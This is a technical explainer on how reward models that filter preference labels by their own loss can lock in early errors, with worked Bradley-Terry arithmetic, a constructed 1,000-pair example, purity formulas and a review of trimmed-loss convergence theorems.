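# Cumulative error in self-selected preference data

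## Preference labels, reward models and filters that use the model's own judgement

A reward model is a neural network that scores the outputs of another AI system. Developers use the scores to train that system, often a chatbot, towards outputs that people prefer. The reward model learns from comparisons in which a person looks at two answers to the same question, or two clips of a robot moving, and marks the better one. The two outputs and the mark form a preference pair. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

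Some preference labels name the wrong winner, and the share that do is the noise rate. Hundreds of thousands of pairs are too many to recheck by hand, so one option is to use the reward model's own scores to pick out suspicious labels. This is self-selection, in which a model's own predictions or losses determine what goes into its training data. A model that has learned a mistake will then tend to keep the labels that agree with it, and further training on those labels strengthens the mistake. Cumulative error is error that grows or persists because early wrong selections shape the model that makes the later ones.

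### From a comparison to a loss

In one example from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic, a user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks for other activities. The annotator preferred a reply that kept talking about board games to one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) reread a sample of the dataset for *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and count this label as a plain mistake.

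The reward model gives each reply a score *r*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the gap between the two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the formula gives the labelled winner. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this version for language models. For robots, *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds up the scores over every step of a clip before applying the same formula.

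Suppose the model scores the dancing-and-hiking reply 1 point above the board-game reply. A label that agrees with the model has a loss of −ln 0.73, or 0.31, while the label the annotator gave has a loss of −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The two losses always differ by exactly the score gap. The loss also determines how strongly each label changes the scores in training. The strength equals one minus the probability of the labelled winner, so it is 0.27 for the label that agrees and 0.73 for the one that doesn't. Without a filter, labels that disagree with the model therefore have the strongest effect. They improve the model when it is wrong and make it worse when the label is wrong, but the loss is the same size in both cases.

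### Where wrong labels come from

Mistakes like the board-game label are one of the six sources of unreliability that Yeh and colleagues found. Some questions are matters of taste, and the annotator knows nothing about the person asking. Some annotators prefer a direct answer, while others prefer a follow-up question. Annotators may also agree about a flaw but disagree about how much it matters. Sometimes both replies give harmful advice, or both are false or irrelevant. If the form has no "both are bad" option, the annotator has to pick one anyway, so the label is weak evidence that the chosen reply is better.

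Simple labelling mistakes are not the main problem. Where annotators in the study disagreed about a pair, different thresholds accounted for 37% of cases, different criteria for 29% and subjectivity for 28%. Where they agreed that both replies were bad, harmful suggestions accounted for 39% and misinformation or irrelevance for 36%. Many of these pairs have no true winner for a filter to recover.

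Language models now do much of the labelling in place of people, and they make their own errors. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, mention judges that favour wordy but factually wrong answers. People have comparable weaknesses. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and found that an assertive tone skewed how many factual errors annotators perceived. This is feature-dependent noise, meaning that the chance of a wrong label depends on what the annotator is comparing. A network can learn such errors because they follow a pattern.

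### The 20–40% figure

*Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduced Collaborative Reward Modeling, in which two reward models filter data for each other. The paper cites three works for its claim that 20–40% of preference pairs in open datasets may be corrupted, but those citations trace back largely to measurements of something else.

One of the three, *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), gives the range in nearly those words. It compiles the range from earlier papers, with separate entries for human labellers, language models and reward models. The human entry, 19–37%, comes from the second work, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), in which 58 people compared six chatbots' answers to a set of 80 questions called MT-Bench.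 Two people judging the same pair of first-turn answers agreed 81% of the time when ties were excluded and 63% when they were included, which gives disagreement rates of 19% and 37%.

The human entry is therefore a rate of disagreement, and it comes from votes cast to evaluate chatbots, not to train them. The upper end also counts cases where one person called a tie and the other did not, even though neither may have named a wrong winner. Gao and colleagues attribute the votes to crowd workers, but Zheng and colleagues describe the voters as mostly graduate students, more skilled than the average crowd worker. The third work, *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), cites human labelling errors as a reason to change the reward used in reinforcement learning. Its experiments were designed to test that change, not to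 count wrong labels.

Two agreement rates that Wang and colleagues quote from the developers support the range better. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The corresponding disagreement rates, about 37% and 27%, fall inside the range and are for preference labels.

Disagreement between labellers is only an indirect measure of error. If two labellers make independent mistakes at the same rate *e*, they disagree on a share 2*e*(1 − *e*) of pairs. Disagreement of 27% then corresponds to mistakes on about 16% of labels, and 19% to about 11%. But if both labellers wrongly prefer the confident answer, they agree with each other, and the disagreement rate misses their shared mistake. The true noise rate could therefore be higher or lower than the published one.

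Other researchers have used models to look for wrong labels. Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the gaps between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For about 25% of the pairs, the average favored the rejected response, even though the models had trained on the original label. As a check, they had GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, label the validation set, and the results showed that the averages do carry information. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the average most strongly supported it, and on 16.4% of the 500 where the average most strongly contradicted it. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a tool that looks for labels at odds with a trained model's predictions, on five datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback,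 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP.

The two methods thus give figures of 25% and 39% for HH-RLHF. Some of the difference may arise because Pan and colleagues score single responses rather than pairs. In *Elephant in the Room* (2024), GPT-4 judged HH-RLHF pairs four times each, choosing the better response without regard to the original label. The researchers classed pairs that split two against two as "vague", a category the other two methods do not have.

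Researchers can count labeling errors directly when a task has a true reward. In two datasets of a simulated robot hand, *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60% and 55% of human labels contradict the task's real reward. Random labels would contradict it about half the time, so these rates suggest that the people were judging by something other than the reward.

Even without careless labellers, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 27% chance that a label favours the lower-scored output when the score gap is 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) generated 300,000 labels from the formula, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless labels. A noise rate between 30% and 40% therefore does not by itself show that a dataset is spoilt. The 20–40% range is best read as a rough guide to how often labellers disagree. Zhang and colleagues also use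 20% and 40% as experimental settings, deliberately flipping those shares of labels to test their method.

### Why people filter by loss

Adding noise to preference data does more harm when the data is already noisy. Gao and colleagues trained a small language model on preferences with controlled amounts of noise and measured how often its outputs beat those of the starting model. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. A filter is therefore worth using if it reduces a dataset's noise rate from above 40% to below 30%.

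The usual filter, small-loss selection, keeps the examples that the current model fits best, on the assumption that their labels are more often right. It goes back to a finding in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017), which Cheng and colleagues cite as its basis. Deep networks can memorise pure noise, but they "tend to prioritize learning simple patterns first". A wrong label that fits no pattern should therefore keep a high loss until the network memorises it. Cheng and colleagues set a threshold on the mismatch between prediction and label, while Zhang and colleagues keep a fixed share of each batch, choosing the pairs with the lowest loss.

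The assumption holds up well against random errors. Zhang and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a dataset at random, trained an ordinary reward model and looked at the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these, 78% had flipped labels. For every 100 pairs, a filter that discards the 40 with the highest loss therefore removes about 31 wrong labels and 9 right ones, leaving about 9 wrong labels among the other 60. The share of labels that are right rises from 60% to about 85%.

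Random flips are easier to detect than consistent annotator bias, though. The 2017 finding is about the order in which a network learns, and it doesn't show that what the network learns first is correct. If annotators keep rewarding a confident tone, that is also a simple pattern, and the labels that fit it will soon have low losses.

Zhang and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the reward model used to find the noisy labels learned from those same labels. Suppose the model favours replies that repeat the user's own words, and scores the board-game reply 1 point higher. The wrong label then has a loss of 0.31, whereas a corrected label would have a loss of 1.31 and the filter would discard it. In machine learning, confirmation bias is a model's growing confidence in its own mistakes after training on data that agree with them. Cheng and colleagues describe the same hazard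 as accumulated error from incorrect selection. They address it with a warm start, training the reward model on some other signal before it begins to filter labels. Zhang and colleagues use peer selection, in which each of several models chooses the training data of another.

### Dropping, flipping and writing labels

A label that a filter has flagged can be handled in several ways, and papers on "cleaning" or "denoising" often don't distinguish between them. Dropping removes the pair from training. Flipping keeps the pair but marks the other output as the winner. Writing a new label means having a model judge the pair, often one that no person ever judged. A model's verdict used as a training target is called a pseudo-label, and repeatedly training a model on its own pseudo-labels is called self-training.

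When a correct label is flagged by mistake, dropping it loses one good example, while flipping it adds an error that matches the model's own judgement and will have a low loss at the next round of filtering. In the example of 100 pairs, dropping the 40 flagged ones leaves 9 wrong labels among 60, while flipping all 40 leaves about 18 among 100. Because each pair has only two possible winners, flipping also replaces the human label with the model's, which makes it close to pseudo-labelling.

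Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets and found that dropping suspect pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. When six public reward models voted on the labels of PKU-SafeRLHF, dropping the pairs whose labels the majority rejected led to a language model with an average reward of 8.48. Flipping those labels led to 3.18, compared with 6.32 for no cleaning at all. They explain that flipping corrects an annotator's mistake but does nothing for a pair in which both answers are bad. They also read 50 pairs that the vote had flagged in another dataset and found that many had a poor prompt, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products with no data about them.

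However, flipping scored higher than dropping on HH-RLHF, 6.84 to 6.28, when the six models had to be unanimous. Wang and colleagues also flipped labels on HH-RLHF, in the fifth of the data that their ten models disagreed with most, and got better reward models from those subsets than with the original labels. This is good evidence that most of those labels were wrong, but it does not show whether flipping works better than dropping. Cheng and colleagues use both operations, dropping labels that look doubtful and flipping only those past a second, higher threshold. Yeh and Li note that, without a ground truth for preferences, they could measure how well the final language model did, but not how many good labels each filter had wrongly rejected. The same limitation applies to nearly all of this work on real data.

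## How one wrong selection leads to the next

A filter that uses the model's own loss runs in a loop. The model scores both outputs in every pair, and the filter keeps only the labels that fit those scores. The model then trains on the remaining labels and scores the pairs again.

An early error can enter with the first set of scores. If the model already favours replies that repeat the user's words, the filter keeps labels that agree with this mistake and drops those that contradict it. With a score gap of 1 point, a contradicting label has a strength of 0.73, compared with 0.27 for an agreeing one, so the filter removes the strongest correction in the data. After retraining, the model fits the remaining labels better and the average loss falls. But no label in the training set now contradicts the mistake, and the next round of filtering starts from the same scores or more extreme ones.

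Han, Yao and colleagues (2018) described this feedback for image classifiers in *Co-teaching*. When a single network selects its own data, the error from a biased selection goes directly back into it with the next batch and accumulates. They compared the network to a student who checks their own exam paper and overlooks mistakes because they are biased towards their own answers.

Cheng and colleagues store every label and filter the whole store again in each round, so a dropped label can return to training if the scores change enough. That change has to come from other pairs, because the dropped label has no effect on the scores while it is out of training.

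### A constructed example with 1,000 pairs

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The model orders 800 of 1,000 preference pairs correctly (group A) and 200 wrongly (group B). Group B could be the pairs in which one reply repeats the user's words. In each group, 30% of the labels are wrong, and the filter keeps a label only if it agrees with the model.

In group A, the filter keeps all 560 right labels and drops all 240 wrong ones. In group B, it keeps all 60 wrong labels and drops all 140 right ones. Purity, the share of kept labels that are right, rises from 70% to 90.3% overall but falls from 70% to zero in group B.

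| Training labels | Group A: right / wrong | Group B: right / wrong | Overall purity | Purity in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 560 / 240 | 140 / 60 | 70% | 70% |
| Disagreeing labels dropped | 560 / 0 | 0 / 60 | 90.3% | 0% |
| Disagreeing labels flipped | 800 / 0 | 0 / 200 | 80% | 0% |

Without the filter, the right labels in group B would have outweighed the wrong ones. If the model's scores are 1 point apart in the wrong direction for every pair in B, the 140 right labels push the scores towards the right order with a combined strength of about 102, while the 60 wrong labels push the other way with about 16. Provided the model treats all the pairs in B alike, training settles where the better output has a 70% chance of winning, a score gap of 0.85 in the right direction. With the filter on, only the push from the wrong labels remains, so training moves the scores further in the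 wrong direction.

Flipping gives group A 800 right labels instead of 560. In group B it turns the 140 right labels into wrong ones, so all 200 are now wrong, and their combined strength in the wrong direction rises from 16 to about 54. The survey *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a similar trade-off. Methods that correct the loss on suspect examples accumulate noise from false corrections, while methods that select low-loss examples train only on the ones that are easy to classify. If the developer also overwrites the stored labels when flipping them, a better model could not recover the original 140 later.

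Average purity can therefore rise by 20 points while an error in one part of the data becomes permanent, unless training on group A also corrects the scores in B. The example is deliberately extreme, because a model is rarely wrong about every pair of a certain kind, and a filter that must keep a fixed share of each batch may keep some labels the model disagrees with.

A milder effect occurs in image classification. Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with random noise in 60% of the labels. They used an F-score, which combines purity with the share of correct labels kept, to measure how well small-loss selection worked in each class. Between the 100th and 200th pass through the data, both the F-score and the number of images kept rose in the classes from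 which the filter kept the most images and fell in those from which it kept the fewest.

Wei and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of data. The model barely improves on a class with few kept images, so the filter gets worse at choosing images for that class. They treat the growing imbalance as separate from accumulated error. Both occur in the constructed example, where group B makes up 20% of the original pairs but less than 10% of the kept ones.

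Rare kinds of data are especially likely to end up in group B. *Sample Selection with Uncertainty of Losses for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) points out that a network at first has large losses on correctly labelled examples of under-represented kinds. A small-loss filter then leaves them out.

### The purity formula

Let *a* be the model's accuracy, meaning the share of pairs it orders correctly, and let *e* be the noise rate. A pair has only two possible winners, so the model and the label agree when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's mistakes are independent of the label errors, the first case has probability *a*(1 − *e*) and the second (1 − *a*)*e*. The purity of the kept labels is then

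$$\text{purity} = \frac{a(1-e)}{a(1-e) + (1-a)e}$$

In the example *a* is 0.8 and *e* is 0.3, which gives 0.56/0.62, or 90.3%. The condition for improvement is easier to read from the odds that a kept label is right:

$$\frac{\text{purity}}{1-\text{purity}} = \frac{a}{1-a} \times \frac{1-e}{e}$$

The second factor is the odds before filtering, which the filter multiplies by *a*/(1 − *a*). That multiplier is greater than 1 only if *a* exceeds one half. If *a* is exactly one half, the filter discards half the data and leaves purity unchanged. If *a* is lower, purity falls below its starting value of 1 − *e*.

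Wen, Kalander and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels*, derived a version for any number of classes. It divides the term (1 − *a*)*e* by the number of wrong classes, because a wrong prediction and a wrong label often fall on different classes. With ten classes, the same accuracy and noise rate give a purity of 98.8%. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so a wrong prediction always matches a wrong label. Results from ten-class image datasets can therefore overstate how well this kind of filter would work on preference data. Wen and colleagues also show that the filter keeps a share *a* of the right labels, which is 80% in the example. All the right labels it discards there are in group B.

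The formula depends on the independence assumption, which self-selection tends to break. In *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019) argue that a model should be used to check a label only if it was not trained on that label. They split the data in half, train on one half and filter the other, and then swap. By their analysis, a network with enough capacity reproduces the noise of its training labels on new examples. Its accuracy is then 1 − *e*, where *e* is the noise rate, and for two classes the purity is (1 − *e*)²/[(1 − *e*)² + *e*²], or 84.5% at a noise rate of 30%.

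A model that has memorised every label it is about to filter is also correct on 70% of the pairs, but it agrees with all the labels, including the wrong ones, so the filter keeps every pair and purity stays at 70%. A model that filters its own training data can fall anywhere between these two cases, depending on how much it has memorised, so the formula's prediction is likely to be too high.

*a* is an average over all the pairs, so it can exceed one half without protecting group B. An overall accuracy of 80% here is 100% in A and 0% in B, and the formula has to hold for each group separately. Han and colleagues note that small-loss selection needs a classifier reliable enough for its low-loss examples to be clean. The classifier therefore has to be reliable on the pairs in group B, and high accuracy elsewhere doesn't help them.

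Filtering can also lower a group's purity while leaving most of the kept labels correct. If the model were right about 40% of group B instead of none, the filter would keep 56 correct labels and 36 wrong ones. Purity would fall from 70% to 61%, but retraining could still move the scores in the right direction. The kept labels become mostly wrong only when the model's accuracy in the group is below the noise rate, here 30%. The convergence theorems in the next section cover what happens over many rounds.

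### Persistence, confidence and spread

A wrong selection can have three results. The mildest is that the error persists. Each round, the model orders the pairs in group B wrongly again, and the filter keeps the same 60 labels. Overall purity stays at 90.3%, so the loop appears to have settled on a good dataset.

The error can also grow in confidence as the score gap widens in the wrong direction. Cross-entropy training on a label aims for a probability of 1, and *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the Bradley-Terry formula reaches 1 only when the score gap is infinite. With 140 labels on one side and 60 on the other, the conflicting labels hold the gap at 0.85. With only the 60 wrong labels left, each training step moves the gap a little further in the wrong direction. The steps shrink because each label's effect falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.05 at a gap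 of 3, so in practice the gap stays finite.

A wider gap makes the error harder to undo. At a gap of 3, a correct label in group B has a loss of 3.05 instead of 1.31, which is further from what the filter accepts. Under a scheme like Cheng and colleagues', which flips labels past a second threshold, a label that was at first only dropped may later be flipped. The model's confidence can't distinguish the two groups, because the filter also removes every conflicting label from group A, where the model is right. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes probabilities that converge to 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models, and adds a penalty to the training objective that keeps the optimal gap finite.

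Third, the error spreads to similar pairs. A network computes its scores from features that many replies share. If training raises the score of one reply because it repeats the user's words, other replies that do the same may also score higher, including some in group A. Suppose this reverses the order of 50 pairs in A. The filter then drops their 35 right labels and keeps their 15 wrong ones. Group B grows to 250 pairs with 75 wrong labels, and overall purity falls from 90.3% to 87.5%.

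Pairs that share an output are linked more directly, because the Bradley-Terry model gives each output a single score. If A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 3. An error in one output's score therefore affects every comparison that includes it. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) analyzes how sensitive these linked probabilities are to changes in one another. In its example, the first output beats a second with probability 0.99, and the second beats a third with probability 0.02, which gives the first a 67% chance of beating the third. Raising 0.99 to 0.999 raises that chance to 95%. The effect is largest when the probabilities are near 0 or 1, so as a model becomes more confident in a wrong preference, the error also becomes more likely to change the order of other pairs.

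Persistence and growing confidence follow almost directly from the arithmetic of the loss. Spread depends on which features the network shares between pairs, and it can also help, since correct labels in group A can improve the scores in group B. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model filtering by its own loss did worse than the same model without a filter, but they measured overall accuracy, which does not separate the three effects.

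### When the scores also change the behaviour

A reward model trained on a fixed dataset can reinforce its errors only through the labels it keeps. In reinforcement learning, errors can often also spread through the agent's behaviour, because that behaviour supplies the next comparisons. Cheng and colleagues train simulated robots this way, storing the agent's movements in a replay buffer. At intervals, the program draws pairs of clips from the buffer, collects labels for them, filters and flips the labels, and retrains the reward model. It then recalculates the reward for everything in the buffer, and the agent learns from the new rewards. The next pairs come from the same buffer, which by then also contains movements that the new rewards encouraged. In a walking task with a noise rate of 20% or more, 1,000 labels arrive in batches of 100, so an error in the first batch can influence the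 clips in the next nine.

Small reward errors can add up as the agent learns. The agent relies on a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward that follows from an action, with rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. Cheng and colleagues prove that if the reward model is off by at most δ per step on average, the Q-function is off by at most δ/(1 − γ) on average. They use γ = 0.99, so the error can grow to as much as 100 times the error per step. This is a worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The averages also cover only the situations the current agent encounters, which change as its behaviour changes.

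Zhang and colleagues tested how reward errors affect the behaviour of language models. They trained one reward model on clean preferences and another with 30% of the labels flipped at random, then used each to train a chatbot. A separate reward model scored the chatbots in place of a human judge. The scores of the chatbot trained on the noisy rewards declined late in training, and that chatbot also moved further from its starting model. The experiment did not collect new comparisons from the changed chatbots, so it covers only the first half of the second route.

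The choice of which clips to compare can reinforce existing errors. Cheng and colleagues use three reward networks and request labels for pairs on which the networks disagree. This uses scarce labels efficiently when the networks make different mistakes. But if all three undervalue the same movement, they agree about it, and the program is less likely to request a label that would correct them. Because the movement earns too little reward, the agent is also less likely to repeat it, so fewer examples enter the buffer. The program keeps dropped labels in storage and may use them again if the scores change, but it has no labels for comparisons it never requested.

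## When the loop corrects itself and when it locks errors in

Whether an early error survives depends largely on how wrong the model is at the start and how strict the filter is. A toy example shows both effects. The reward model treats a group of similar pairs alike, giving the true order the same probability *p* in each pair, and 30% of the labels are wrong. The filter keeps a label if the model gives it a probability above a threshold *q*, or equivalently a loss below −ln *q*.

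A right label has probability *p* and a wrong one 1 − *p*, so the filter keeps the right labels when *p* > *q* and the wrong ones when *p* < 1 − *q*. In training, each right label pushes *p* up with strength 1 − *p* and each wrong label pushes it down with strength *p*. While the filter keeps both kinds, the net push is

$$0.7(1-p) - 0.3p = 0.7 - p$$

and *p* moves towards 0.7. If only right labels remain, every push is upwards and *p* goes to 1. If only wrong labels remain, it goes to 0.

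When *q* is 0.4, a group that starts at *p* = 0.5 keeps all its labels at first and moves towards 0.7. Once *p* passes 0.6, the probability of the wrong labels falls below 0.4, so the filter drops them and *p* continues to 1. A group that starts at 0.35 loses its right labels in the first round, and *p* goes to 0. The score gaps at these two starting points differ by only 0.62.

When *q* is 0.2, the group that starts at 0.35 keeps all its labels and recovers, but only to 0.7. The wrong labels still have a probability of 0.3 at that point, so the filter never removes them. Group B in the earlier example, which has a score gap of 1 in the wrong direction, starts at 0.27. It also recovers when *q* is 0.2, but it falls to 0 when *q* is 0.4.

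| Threshold *q* | Starts that end at 0 | Starts that end at 0.7 | Starts that end at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | all | none |
| 0.2 | below 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | above 0.8 |
| 0.4 | below 0.4 | none | above 0.4 |
| 0.5 | below 0.5 | none | above 0.5 |

The trade-off follows from two inequalities. Every group that starts below *q* is trapped. A group that starts undecided loses its wrong labels only if *p* passes 1 − *q* before it settles at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the noise rate, and that requires *q* > *e*. At a noise rate of 30%, any fixed threshold strict enough to clean the undecided groups therefore also traps every group that starts below 0.3. Changing the threshold during training avoids part of this conflict. A threshold of 0.2 lifts the group from 0.35 to 0.7, and a switch to 0.4 then takes it to 1. This supports using a schedule like the one in Cheng and colleagues' RIME,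 which is tolerant at first and stricter later.

### What the one-number model leaves out

At 0.7 the model already orders every pair in the group correctly, so going from 0.7 to 1 makes it more confident but no more accurate. In a trapped group, the model orders every pair incorrectly. Judged by accuracy, the tolerant filter is therefore better, and using no filter is better still.

Filters are useful because real networks, unlike this one-number model, can memorise individual wrong labels. The model therefore shows the drawback of a strict filter but not its main benefit.

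It also leaves out generalisation from other pairs. If correct labels in group A raise *p* in group B above *q*, group B starts getting correct labels again and recovers. Training on other pairs can also push a group below the threshold.

Chance matters more in small groups. With ten labels and a noise rate of 30%, there is a 5% chance that six or more are wrong, and then even unfiltered training moves the group in the wrong direction. If a group's noise rate is above 50%, the stable value without a filter is already on the wrong side, so the group eventually ends up on that side wherever it starts, unless the filter removes the incorrect majority.

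### Iterative trimmed loss minimisation

Many filters keep a fixed share of the data instead of applying a fixed threshold. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, analysed this version over many rounds. Their algorithm starts with a model trained on all *n* samples. It then repeats two steps:

1. Select the share α of the samples with the smallest loss under the current model.
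2. Retrain the model on those samples only.

The aim is to find the parameters θ and the subset *S* that together have the smallest total loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \min_{S:\,|S|=\lfloor \alpha n\rfloor}\ \sum_{i\in S} f_\theta(s_i)$$

Finding the subset and parameters that together minimize the loss exactly is hard even for linear regression, so the algorithm alternates between selecting the best subset for the current parameters and retraining to find the best parameters for that subset. If the retraining is exact, neither step can raise the total loss on the kept data, whether the loop is removing errors or locking them in.

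Keeping a fixed share of the pairs can correct a group whose errors a threshold would lock in. Suppose the group from the one-number model is the whole dataset and the filter keeps 65% of it. If *p* is below 0.5, the wrong labels have the smallest losses, so out of every 100 pairs the filter keeps all 30 with wrong labels and fills the other 35 places with correctly labeled pairs. Because the right labels outnumber the wrong ones, *p* rises above 0.5, and from then on the filter keeps only right labels. With a share of 55%, only 25 right labels get in, and *p* settles at 0.45. The share has to be above 2*e* to bring *p* above 0.5 and no higher than 1 − *e* to end with only right labels, so no share does both when the noise rate is one third or more.

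The correction depends on having a single group. In the earlier example with 1,000 pairs, a share of 65% keeps 650 labels. The 560 right labels in group A and the 60 wrong labels in group B agree with the model, so the loop selects them first, which leaves 30 places. Even if right labels from B fill all 30, the wrong labels kept from B outnumber them two to one.

### The one-step bound

Shen and Sanghavi's theorems are about regression, where the model predicts a number. A clean sample has the output φ(*x*)ᵀθ\* plus some random measurement noise of size σ. Here φ(*x*) is a list of features and θ\* the true parameters. A bad sample has some other value *r* in place of φ(*x*)ᵀθ\*. The loss is the squared error. After one round, with high probability,

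$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\psi^+(b_t)}{\psi^-(\alpha n)}\,\|\theta_t-\theta^*\| + \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\varphi_t + c\,\xi_t\,\sigma}{\psi^-(\alpha n)}$$

The left side is the distance from the true parameters after the round, and ‖θ*ₜ* − θ\*‖ is the distance before it. *bₜ* is the number of bad samples the filter kept. ψ⁺ is the strongest influence that any subset of that size can have on the parameters in any direction, and ψ⁻ is the weakest. φ*ₜ* is the pull of the kept bad samples, and ξ*ₜ* grows with the size of the features. If the filter keeps no bad samples, *bₜ* and φ*ₜ* are both zero and only measurement noise remains. The more bad samples it keeps, the more of the old error carries over into the next round.

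### Theorem 7: one true model and some bad samples

For a dataset with a clean share α\*, Theorem 7 simplifies the bound to

$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta^*\| \le \kappa_t\,\|\theta_t-\theta^*\| + c_1\sqrt{\kappa_t}\,\sigma + \frac{c_2\,\xi_t}{n}\,\sigma$$

If the bad outputs are arbitrary, even chosen by an adversary, κ*ₜ* is at most 1/2. Each round then at least halves the distance to the true parameters, apart from the noise terms. If the bad outputs are random, κ*ₜ* shrinks as the model improves, so the correction speeds up. For small σ, a better model keeps fewer bad samples, which improves the next model further.

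The theorem requires the filter to keep a smaller share than the clean share, α < α\*. Suppose 700 of 1,000 samples are clean and the filter keeps 650, of which 50 are bad. It has kept 600 clean samples and left out 100, so each bad sample it kept can be matched with a different left-out clean sample whose loss is at least as large. The loss of a clean sample depends only on measurement noise and on how far the model is from the truth. A bad sample that gets through therefore can't disagree with the model more than its matched clean sample does, which limits its influence on the model. If the filter kept 750 samples, at least 50 would have to be bad, however large their losses were.

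The features also have to be well-conditioned, meaning that every subset of size α*n* contains enough information about every parameter. Rare features break this condition. Suppose a feature such as repeated words appears only in the 200 pairs of group B. A subset of 650 pairs can leave out all 200, and retraining on that subset cannot determine the feature's weight. In the bound, ψ⁻ is then zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for groups like B, where self-selection is most dangerous.

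Finally, the clean share has to exceed a constant that the theorem doesn't specify, though the proof gives a rough idea of its size. The proof sets κ*ₜ* equal to 2√2 ψ⁺(*bₜ*)/ψ⁻(α*n*), which for features of unit variance is at least about 2.83 times the fraction of kept samples that are bad. To hold κ*ₜ* at 1/2 even when every bad sample is kept, the clean share has to be at least about 85%. The worst-case guarantee therefore doesn't cover noise rates of 20–40%. The result for random outputs may cover higher noise rates than the worst-case guarantee, but its constants are also unspecified.

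### Why some error remains

With more data, the last term in Theorem 7 shrinks to zero but the middle term, *c*₁√κ*ₜ* σ, does not. Measurement noise scatters the clean outputs around their true values, and some bad outputs fall within that scatter by chance. The filter keeps these bad samples because their losses are as small as those of clean samples. Doubling the dataset doubles both the clean samples and these bad ones, so the bad samples' share of the kept data stays the same.

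Shen and Sanghavi confirmed this in simulations with 100 parameters. When the measurement noise was large, a model trained only on the clean samples kept improving as the dataset grew, while the filtered model stopped improving. With a tenth of that noise, the two models performed similarly up to about 25,000 samples. In preference data, the closest equivalent to large measurement noise is a pair of almost equally good outputs, where a wrong label has only a slightly higher loss than a right one.

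### Theorem 8: several consistent patterns

Theorem 8 covers data from several sources, each with its own true parameters. Some annotators might reward accuracy and others a confident tone. If the filter keeps a smaller share than source *j* contributes, the bound has the same form as before, with the distance measured to *j*'s parameters and

$$\kappa_t \le c\,\max\left\{\frac{\sqrt{\|\theta_t-\theta^*_{(j)}\|^2+\sigma^2}}{\min_{k\neq j}\sqrt{\|\theta_t-\theta^*_{(k)}\|^2+\sigma^2}},\ \frac{\log n}{n}\right\}$$

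The fraction compares the model's distance from source *j* with its distance from the nearest other source. The loop moves towards *j* only if κ*ₜ* is below 1, so the model must start closer to *j* than to any other source by some margin. The margin grows as the filter keeps a smaller share, because source *j* then makes up less of what the guarantee can be based on. More measurement noise also makes the condition stricter, unless the share is large.

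The theorem doesn't distinguish a correct source from an incorrect one. If 60% of the labels reward accuracy, 40% reward a confident tone and the filter keeps 35%, the theorem applies to both sources. A model that starts close enough to the confident-tone pattern will converge to it at the same kind of rate. If the filter keeps 55%, the theorem covers only the accuracy source, but it doesn't rule out the loop ending up somewhere else.

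### Experiments from 2018

Shen and Sanghavi also tested the algorithm on neural networks, which their theorems do not cover. In one experiment they took 5% of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave 40% of the images wrong labels. The errors were systematic: all the mislabeled images of a given digit got the same wrong label. A small network trained on all the images reached 66.7% accuracy. One round of filtering raised this to 74.3% and five rounds to 85.0%, compared with 92.4% for training on the clean images alone. Five rounds therefore closed about 70% of the gap, and the first round alone closed about 30%.

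Systematic errors resemble annotator bias more than random errors do, so the result is good evidence that the loop can help. But the conditions were favorable. Right labels still outnumbered wrong ones 60 to 40, and the researchers knew the noise rate and set the filter to keep 5 percentage points less than the clean share. They also restarted the network from random weights in every round, so a new model inherited earlier errors only through the selected data. The results are medians of five runs.

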